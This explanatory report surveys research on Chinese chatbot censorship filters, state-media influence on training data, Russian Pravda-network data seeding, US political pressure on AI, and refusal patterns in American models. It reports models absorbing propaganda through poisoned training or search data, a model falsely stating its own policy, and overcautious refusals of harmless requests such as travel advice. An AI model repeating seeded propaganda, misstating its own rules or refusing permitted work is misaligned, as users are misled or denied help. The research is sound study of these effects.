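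To find these filters, the researchers tested five services in March 2025: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong). Software typed each of the 240 versions into each service five times, with web search switched on. To see where the blocking happened, the researchers compared what appeared on the screen with what the service had sent to the browser.

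An input filter checks the question before the model sees it. Kimi's filter blocked a question about China's leader when it was in Simplified Chinese, but not always when it was in Traditional Chinese. Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao all blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both scripts. They also blocked a question about "May 35th", a coded name for 4 June, the date of the massacre. The four services' input filters were very consistent, nearly always blocking the same question in all five attempts.

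If the question gets through, the service may search the web, and a filter can act before or after the results arrive. Kimi blocked 121 attempts after a search. DeepSeek answered 22% of questions when it completed a search and 88% when it skipped the search. This gap does not prove that the search results caused the blocking, because DeepSeek determined when to search and may have searched more often on sensitive subjects.

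The last filter checks the answer while the model is writing it. Services show text a few words at a time so that users don't have to wait, so a user may read part of an answer before the filter removes it. Qwen wrote an English answer that correctly named Xi Jinping, then replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content. DeepSeek removed its answer to the same question in at least four of five attempts in each language. On average, the answers that Qwen and DeepSeek removed were almost as long as the ones they kept.

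Output filters were much less consistent than input filters. Of 349 questions that an output filter blocked at least once, it blocked only 29 in all five attempts. The wording of an answer varies between attempts, so a name or phrase that triggers the filter may appear in one answer but not another.

The table gives the number of questions, out of 80 in each language, that Ablove and colleagues found each service blocking at least once.

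| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Total of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao, though both are subject to the same law, so companies evidently have a lot of freedom in how they comply. But Doubao was not necessarily more open, because the researchers counted only blocking by filters. A chatbot whose model declines to answer or gives a bland official answer would look uncensored in this table.

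The team also ran its tests from outside mainland China, so people inside the country may encounter different filters and search results. In these tests, the 33 web domains that appeared most often in the services' search results included seven that China's national firewall blocks, among them Wikipedia and The New York Times.

Some controls act on the user rather than on a single answer. Testing by hand, Pan and Xu found that Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, sometimes ended a conversation and erased it from the user's history. The national standard requires companies to suspend service to people who repeatedly enter forbidden content.

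### How often the models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 2). They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. Most questions took the form "Please tell me about" a person, event or law. Because answers vary, they asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, though they could not reach 100 for Ernie Bot at every setting.

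In Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o never refused. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals.

Refusals depended heavily on the subject. The supplement to Pan and Xu shows that BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues and protests, and rarely on historical events, Chinese leaders or government policies. The other Chinese models followed a similar pattern. DeepSeek's website, by contrast, kept deleting Xi Jinping's name. Pan and Xu reached the models through the interfaces that companies offer to software developers, which may have lighter filters than the public websites. If so, the censorship of Xi's name comes more from the filters than from the models.

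The 60% rate is not comparable to the 95% that the national standard now requires, because regulators would want a chatbot to answer some of the 145 questions, such as those about the Charity Law or Deng Xiaoping. The standard also took effect after the researchers had finished testing.

### When the models answer wrongly

The results on accuracy are more mixed, and models with high refusal rates did not always have high rates of inaccuracy. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. Ernie Bot's rate was about 12 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5's, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were no worse than the American models.

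The wrong answers took three forms. One was refutation, in which the model disputes the question. When the researchers asked about Wei Jingsheng, a well-known democracy activist, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one, and added that everyone should obey the law.

Avoidance means answering without the essential facts. When asked about internet censorship, a model left out the national firewall and wrote that the government managed the internet lawfully to create a "clean space". This is the study's clearest example of a chatbot repeating propaganda as well as withholding information.

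The third form is fabrication. One model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Fabrication is the weakest evidence of deliberate censorship, because all language models sometimes invent facts, especially on subjects that rarely appear in their training data. The Chinese internet barely mentions Liu, which might be enough to explain the mistake. Whatever the cause, the answer misleads users, who may be less likely to notice than if the chatbot had refused to answer. Pan and Xu argue that this matters most for people who know little about politics and turn to a chatbot for basic facts.

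### Did the rules cause the refusals?

Chinese models might refuse more often for reasons other than the 2023 rules. They are trained on different text, their developers have different customers, and some may be less capable. Pan and Xu tested these explanations in two ways.

The researchers first asked the questions in both English and Chinese. If censored Chinese text were the main cause, a model should be much more open in English. The models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This test has a weakness, because each model learns from text in both languages, and what it learns from one can affect its answers in the other.

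The researchers looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions on subjects that people in China can read about on Baidu, the country's leading search engine. A model that refused because it was generally weak, or because its customers wanted brief answers, should refuse these too, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller. This is strong evidence against general weakness as the explanation. It is weaker evidence against censored data, because Chinese websites also cover the less sensitive subjects openly. The high number of refusals is better evidence against censored data, since a model that lacked information would often guess, as in the case of Liu Xiaobo.

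The version of ChatGLM that the researchers used came out before the Measures took effect, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. This suggests that the Measures may have increased refusals, but ChatGLM is only one early model, and its academic origins might also explain why it refused less.

Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that the regulations caused the refusals. They compared different models, not the same model with and without the rules. They also used fixed wording, and a model might answer differently when asked about Ai Weiwei the artist than about Ai Weiwei the democracy activist. The regulations are still the best explanation, especially given the regulator's own account of making companies change their data and filters. Censored training data may explain part of the gap, but that censorship is also largely the result of state control.

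The exact percentages are probably out of date. Pan and Xu tested models from 2023 and 2025, Ablove and colleagues tested services from March 2025, and every company involved has changed its products since. The two studies are better evidence of how the system works than of how often a Chinese chatbot would refuse to answer today.

### Does censorship hold back Chinese AI?

If controlling chatbots made them much worse, China would have to choose between censoring them and competing for the lead in AI. The evidence on whether it does is indirect, because nobody can observe how the same companies would have done without the rules.

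These controls burden companies, which must screen data, maintain the keyword and question lists, employ monitors and repeat the safety assessment after important updates. The burden is heavier for a start-up than for Alibaba. When a filter erases an answer, the company has already paid for the computing power that produced it. Filters and cautious training also prevent chatbots from answering some harmless requests. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions that praise Mao Zedong.

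Chinese regulation can also lead companies to withdraw popular features. Shortly before the companion chatbot rules took effect, the operators of Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced that they were suspending their AI agent features, Xinhua reported. Those rules are mostly about emotional dependency, so the suspensions are not evidence about political censorship.

The government has designed the system to limit the damage its controls do. It exempts research, so developers can train the most capable model possible and deal with most restrictions when they release it to the public. Regulators also softened the Measures before adopting them. The law firm Han Kun (2023) found that the final version gave immature services more leeway than the April draft and put more emphasis on encouraging innovation. The 5% limit on unnecessary refusals also partly protects users from overcautious companies.

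Approval does not appear to be a serious bottleneck, as companies filed more than half as many new services in September and October 2026 as in all of 2024. But the register lists only approved services, so it does not show how many companies gave up, how long the others waited, or whether their chatbots would have been better without the rules.

Censorship probably makes Chinese chatbots worse at discussing politics and more expensive to run. It probably does little to slow progress in areas such as mathematics and programming, where few questions involve forbidden subjects. China's lag behind the United States is more likely due to a shortage of advanced chips than to censorship. If that is right, the Chinese government can keep tight control over chatbots at home and still compete for the lead in AI.

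## Can state media shape models that the state does not control?

China's chatbot rules do not bind OpenAI or Anthropic, but state-coordinated media in their training data may still influence their models.

The best evidence that state media can shape models the state does not control comes from *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, which Nature published in May 2026. The paper reports six studies, five about China and one about 37 other countries. The authors say none is decisive alone.

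### State-coordinated text in the training data

Companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers started with CulturaX, an open collection of text for training language models. It derives from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that is one of the largest sources of training data.

They compared its Chinese documents with two sets of state-coordinated articles: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Software split every document into overlapping runs of five words and scored each pair from 0 (no runs in common) to 1 (the same runs in the same proportions). A score of 0.2 or higher counted as a match. Two documents with 400 different runs each would have to share 80 of them to reach 0.2. Human readers generally suspected copying at that score.

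About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The rate ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions, and was close to the average among documents about football and the weather. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so a developer who avoided those websites would still collect most of this text.

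An open dataset shows only what developers could have used, so the researchers checked whether commercial models had memorised state-coordinated phrases. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished the state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text. They then gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it could complete the rest almost word for word. Two Claude models and three OpenAI models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

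The models had probably been trained on the state text. Official prose is repetitive, so a model might predict some endings without having been trained on them, but the researchers estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones. However, a model can memorize a slogan without producing answers that favour the government that wrote it.

### What the text does to a model

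To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave extra pre-training to Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained some versions on scripted news, some on unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and from the same dates, and some on Chinese web pages that did not match the state-coordinated articles. Every version then received the same post-training in English.

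The researchers asked each version 144 questions about Chinese politics and used GPT-4o to judge whether its answers were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when the question was in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but to a lesser extent.

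The table summarises how the original model and versions with 64,000 extra documents answered one question in Chinese.

| Extra training text | Is China an autocracy? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Other Chinese web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, the system is a hybrid |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democracy |

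This is the paper's strongest causal evidence, because the researchers changed the training text themselves and could compare the results. But the conditions favoured a large effect. The model was small, was weak in Chinese and was trained on the propaganda last, and later text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. A commercial developer would mix the same articles with far more text from other sources. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1, but they do not know how closely their setup resembles commercial training.

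The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, whose writing shares with Chinese some of the units of text that models process. English answers changed too, but less.

### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, they should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Researchers tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same 70 questions about China in both languages. They translated the answers so that the nine research assistants judging them could not tell which language the model had been asked in. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

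A larger test used language models to judge the answers. The Chinese answer was more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Within each company, the larger model had the higher percentage. These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much, so many small differences could produce a high figure.

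The pattern also appeared in answers to real users' questions. The researchers took 822 questions from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of the questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. In a separate sample of political conversations with ChatGPT in Chinese, half the users wanted it to write something for them, such as a school essay or a work document, so a slanted answer could reach people who never used the chatbot.

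The main rival explanation is that people who write in Chinese may think better of China's government, even when they are not following a script. The experiment with Llama partly supports this, since other Chinese web pages also made the model somewhat more favourable to the government. But scripted news had a larger effect, so ordinary opinion is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Beyond China

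The last study tested whether the same thing happens elsewhere. The researchers chose 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, so that local media would supply much of the text about local politics. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in that language and English. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the models' answers tended to be in the local language. For the countries with the most press freedom, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly more critical.

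The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, which suggests that those languages do not simply produce warmer answers on any subject. It persisted when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison. But countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. For example, fear of punishment may stop ordinary people from criticising their government online, which would be an effect of state control but not of state media.

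The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the paper's authors, has since repeated several of the tests on 2026 models. Across 38 countries, pro-government slant in the local language tended to be stronger where the press was less free, with a correlation of -0.89 between press freedom and slant (-1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Every model was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

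The newer models also completed far more of the state phrases. Larger models memorise more of everything, so this alone does not show that state media now influence the newer models more. Waight and colleagues disclose on the project's website that Messing accepted a job at Google DeepMind after Nature accepted the paper.

### What the studies show together

The six studies are more convincing together because any rival explanation has to fit all of them. National pride, for example, might explain why models praise China more in Chinese, but not why scripted news shifts a model more than other Chinese news about similar events, or why slant varies with press freedom across dozens of countries.

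Research on other political subjects also links training text to models' opinions. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied three families of models with public training data. They compared the positions in that data with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, and found a correlation of 0.88. Most of the models already held these positions before post-training. The study covered only eight issues, and a correlation does not prove cause, but the finding is consistent with models tending to adopt the positions that are common in their training text.

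The size of the effect on commercial models is still unknown. To measure it, a company would have to train the same model with and without state media, which would be extremely expensive. Waight and colleagues also warn that they could identify only some of the text the Chinese state has influenced. Companies might remove the gap between languages, perhaps by having the chatbot translate every question before answering it, but this would hide the influence without removing it.

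These findings weaken the claim that winning the AI race would protect democracies from authoritarian propaganda. Chinese state media had probably influenced the leading models in these tests, even though American companies built them. China's government scripts news to persuade readers, and Waight and colleagues believe that the effect of this news on AI has so far been unintentional. They fear that governments will now try to influence models on purpose.

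### The Pravda network

Russia may already be trying to shape such models through the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network had about 150 sites, around 40 of them in Russian with names that refer to regions of Ukraine. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read them, and one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder.

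The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people. The network's huge output and small audience make this plausible but do not prove its operators' intent. Links to the network have also spread to more widely read sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports finding them in Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that X users add to misleading posts.

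Data seeding through pre-training takes months, and the pages must first get past the developer's filters. Through web search, it can work almost immediately.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, ran the best-known test. It asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers.

A second test, a month later, found much less repetition. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8%), and four of those used the site to support the false claim. About a third of the other 30 treated the site as one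 side of conflicting reports, which could make it look more credible than it is.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the 34 citations to "data voids", which are subjects with little reliable information online. Five of their questions came from NewsGuard, five concerned obscure claims from Pravda sites, and three concerned well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had debunked. The NewsGuard questions produced 14 of the citations, the obscure claims produced 20, and the well-known falsehoods produced none. The researchers argue that successful seeding would have produced citations across all three groups.

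Seeding and data voids can work together, which weakens that argument. Someone who invents a story about a secret laboratory also creates a subject that no reliable source has covered. A propagandist who understood this would concentrate on obscure claims. The study still shows that people who ask ordinary questions about well-known events are unlikely to get Pravda material.

### Why the tests disagree

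The choice of questions explains only part of the difference. All of NewsGuard's questions were about stories from the Pravda network, while the European researchers also included widely debunked claims. But even if all 21 bad answers had come from the five NewsGuard questions, the rate for those would have been 13%, still well below 33%.

The two tests also covered different chatbots, with NewsGuard including six that the later study did not, such as Perplexity and Mistral's le Chat. The later study found large differences among the four it tested. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot.

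The two teams may also have counted differently. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that identified it as false, and that it did not publish all its questions or its scoring rules. Without them, nobody can repeat the test exactly. Chatbots may also have improved between the two tests, since the publicity around NewsGuard's report put more accurate information about the network online.

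Web search complicates the comparison further. A chatbot without search has only its training data to draw on, so it should have no information about a story that appeared later. Alyukov and colleagues used the public versions of chatbots that can search the web and did not compare answers with search on and off, so their results cannot show whether a false claim came from training or from a search.

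Neither sample is large. The 416 answers are 13 questions asked 32 times each, so they are better evidence of how consistent chatbots are than of Russian disinformation in general. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, argues, probably correctly, that the two results do not contradict each other, because propaganda works best where there is little other information. NewsGuard's 33% is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user would see, and the 5% comes from a small set of questions in English.

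Newer research has looked at language and search separately. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tests open-weight models with prompts based on Russian disinformation and treats the language of the prompt as an "ideological switch". In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) studied how retrieving state media articles affects a model's answers. They asked four models which country owned each of 251 disputed territories. When a model retrieved one country's state media, its answers moved towards that country's claims. Articles in English, which governments publish mainly for foreigners, had the strongest effect.

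In half of the 16 combinations tested, state media also made the models agree less often with Wikipedia. The four models, all from 2024, could retrieve only state media, so the experiment resembles an extreme data void. It suggests that planting propaganda for models to find through search can work if propaganda dominates the results.

Russia's official outlets may matter more than the Pravda network. Li and colleagues found 8.3 million pages from Russian state media in a large English training dataset, more than from any other country except the United States. For a closer comparison of Russia and Ukraine, they used about 216,000 English articles from Russian state-controlled outlets but could find only about 4,000 from Ukrainian equivalents.

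### Do American models protect authoritarian leaders?

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (Oversight Board, 2026), a July report by the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, found that leading American models were less likely to criticise governments that restrict political speech. That August, Osmonbekov (2026) connected this finding with the Nature paper in the Fortune article *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship*.

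In March 2026, the Board asked eight American models and two from DeepSeek to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). All the requests were in English and came from Australia, where such criticism is legal.

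On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the freer ones. Refusal rates differed widely among models, as the Board's figures for eight of them show.

| Model | Refusals, freer places | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
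| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Its replies sometimes included the false claim that it did not make such material about any political leader.

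When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments, so these refusals do not show that they favor authoritarian ones. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, but often because of the danger. Of 232 answers stating that there was no good reason to protest against a restrictive government, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of 145 such answers about freer governments.

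Post-training seems a more likely cause of the refusals than state media. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing, though their developers also train on web text. Developers who teach a model to avoid putting people in danger may also make it reluctant to criticise governments that punish their critics.

Local speech laws do not fully explain the pattern either. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against Turkey's president, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, where criticism is legal. The Board says it cannot determine the cause. Its report is also inconsistent in places. For example, a table lists refusals by Gemini 3 Flash for requests that, according to the text, it never refused.

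The effect on users could be the same whatever the cause. The Board gives the example of people in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia and get less help than with other protests. But it tested the underlying models through developers' interfaces, not the chatbots the public uses, and only two of its seven types of request asked for non-violent criticism.

### Filtering out propaganda

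Developers could try to remove state propaganda from training data. The Latvian company Tilde did this for TildeOpen, an open-weight model for 34 European languages. Bergmanis and colleagues, who built the model, say that as far as they know, nobody had filtered data this way before.

They first blocked websites on lists of known disinformation sources, including the Pravda network and Russian outlets under European Union sanctions. They regard blocking the sanctioned sites as a legal duty. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they used software to sort that text into 200 groups by topic. They deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

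The company's tests covered grammar, reading comprehension, general knowledge and translation. TildeOpen did well on most of them for a model of its size, so the filtering does not seem to have seriously harmed its general abilities. But these tests do not measure whether the model repeats less propaganda as a result.

Blocking known government and news sites would probably miss most state-coordinated text in Chinese, because nearly nine in ten of the state-coordinated documents that Waight and colleagues found were on other sites. Matching the text itself would catch more copies, but deleting them would also remove facts about Chinese politics that are hard to find elsewhere.

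Filtering by topic catches more propaganda but does more damage, because it deletes exiled Russian journalists' reports on the war along with Kremlin press releases. It also removes writing on LGBT subjects, which the Russian government itself censors. These deletions may create new data voids. A model trained on little Russian-language text about the war may depend more on whatever a web search finds, including Pravda pages.

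Someone also has to decide which sources count as propaganda. Li and colleagues offer developers a starting point with a dataset of 118 million state media articles from 136 countries, in which each outlet is labelled by how much control its government has. The labels come from the State Media Monitor database, which classes the BBC as independent and Russia's RT as controlled, along with Al Jazeera, Voice of America and Radio Free Asia. The two American outlets moved into the controlled category only in 2025. A developer who deleted every controlled outlet would remove Russian propaganda along with some of the reporting meant to counter it.

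Like the Chinese rules for training data, Tilde's method excludes sources and subjects that someone has judged harmful. The important differences are that Tilde published what it removed and that people can easily choose another model. If governments required every developer to use the same topic filter, those differences would largely disappear. Blocking a short public list of proven disinformation sites carries much less risk of censorship than deleting everything about war or history.

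### Better sources and more disclosure

Adding reliable text may be safer than deleting bad text. Li and colleagues found that the share of English-language state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise happened because independent outlets blocked automated programs from collecting their pages, while controlled outlets mostly did not block them. These figures apply the outlets' 2025 labels to every year, but using the 2022 labels also gives a steep rise, from 33% to 82%.

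State media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, so these figures do not mean that propaganda dominates English training data. The problem is greater in languages with little text online. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and more than half of those state media pages came from controlled outlets. A few more independent publishers could make a real difference in such languages. AI companies could pay these publishers for their articles, which would also give the publishers a reason to let the companies access their sites.

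A chatbot that searches the web can also draw on several sides of a dispute. In the experiment on disputed territories, models gave more consistent answers across languages when they could retrieve state media from all the countries involved. But their answers were no more accurate when judged against Wikipedia, so balancing one government's claims against another's cannot replace independent reporting. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines should warn users, and the chatbots that rely on them, when a subject has few reliable sources.

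Ceron and colleagues want laws that require developers to be more open about their training data. The European Union's AI Act already includes transparency requirements, which Tilde says it followed in describing its sources and filters. The Oversight Board wants companies to publish government requests that affect their models and to tell users when a law or official pressure has changed an answer.

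A list of websites would not reveal most of the influence that Waight and colleagues found, because scripted articles had spread far beyond official sites. Researchers would need to search the training text itself. Companies that did not want to publish that text could run the matching software themselves and report the results for each language.

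## Do democratic governments and company owners steer chatbots politically too?

Democratic governments can press companies to change what their chatbots say about politics, and the companies' owners can change it themselves. Both have happened in the United States. Since 2025, the federal government has set political terms for the language models it buys, and Elon Musk's company xAI has had to explain several times why its chatbot, Grok, was following political instructions.

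### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars them from favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily find out about them.

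That exception lets a company sell a model with a political lean if it is open about the lean, for example by disclosing the system prompt. If a company breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company the cost of removing the model. The company faces no fine and can keep selling the same model to other customers.

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of a White House strategy published the same day, contains three measures on political content. The first repeats the purchasing rule. Under the second, NIST is to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. Under the third, CAISI is to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. The plan includes no equivalent test of how American models treat the American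 government.

Trump left the details of the order to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask each seller for an acceptable-use policy, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for the system prompt, the types of output that filters block, the results of bias tests and any changes the company made to comply with another government's rules. OMB's guidance exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

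Unlike China's national standard, the guidance has no pass mark. Each agency decides how much slant is too much, usually from documents the seller supplies. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised OMB for letting companies evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

### Would the order change everyone's chatbot?

The case for the order is that a government, like any other customer, may set terms for what it buys. Agencies use these models to draft documents and answer questions from the public, so they have good reason to want tools that don't take sides.

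Some evidence also suggests that models have leaned left. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw most of the models as leaning left on average, though Republicans saw a stronger lean. But these ratings don't show that developers intended the lean, and the order forbids only intentional bias.

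Critics reply that companies will adjust all their products to please one large buyer. Training a separate model for the government is expensive, so the public would probably also get the model trained to satisfy federal officials. Trump seemed to want this. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported that when he signed the order, he encouraged "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology.

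A company could satisfy the government more easily by writing a special system prompt for federal users and leaving the public version alone. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had done this or changed the public version. If ChatGPT's answers moved to the right, OpenAI's motive might be federal contracts or its many Republican customers.

The order's wording also allows officials to apply it to only one political side. Its only example of a dogma is DEI, and all three of its examples of biased AI are complaints from the right.

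### From principles to contracts in 2026

The Pentagon adopted a similar rule in January 2026. Its new AI strategy bans models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers (Defense One, 2026). A critic quoted in R Street's *Tech leader* agreed that armed forces need accurate facts, but asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an enemy's intentions. Under the same strategy, the Pentagon planned to give its staff access to Grok, the chatbot with the best-documented history of political instructions from its maker.

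The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for many agencies, tried to turn the principles into a standard clause. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have banned foreign AI systems and stopped models from refusing requests because of a company's own policies. It would also have let the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" without disclosing the tests.

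Companies objected, and a revised draft in June did not satisfy them. One trade group told GSA that contractors could not, as a general matter, "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Many contractors sell access to other companies' models and have no control over how those models are trained.

The final clause is much weaker. GSA removed the ban on embedding partisan judgments and most mentions of the "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and objective. If the government ends a contract because the company broke its terms, the company is liable for removal costs only up to 25% of the order's value. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content"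 and can suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October, but GSA still has to put it through formal rulemaking, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, reported that civil liberties groups were relieved but still worried. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and feared that officials could use the phrase to reject companies whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still try to coerce a company, but that the shorter clause gave fewer opportunities to do so.

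The government used its buying power against Anthropic in a dispute over the limits the company had set on the use of its models, not over political slant. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Federal judge Rita Lin blocked both actions in March, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. She called the government's treatment of Anthropic "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as quoted in The Decoder's *Federal judge blocks Trump's ban on Anthropic AI models*.

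Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* was temporary. A separate Pentagon designation stayed in force after an appeals court refused to suspend it on 8 April, according to Capture Corner, a site for government contractors. A company that has seen this may hesitate to annoy the government over its chatbot's politics, regardless of what the contract clause requires.

### How companies have changed the answers

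The White House order mentions an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Google's Gemini drew such pictures in February 2024, including Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. After users posted the images online, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible, explained that Google had deliberately tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also unintentionally become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

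Grok received more direct political instructions in 2025. In February, users who asked Grok about its system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it.

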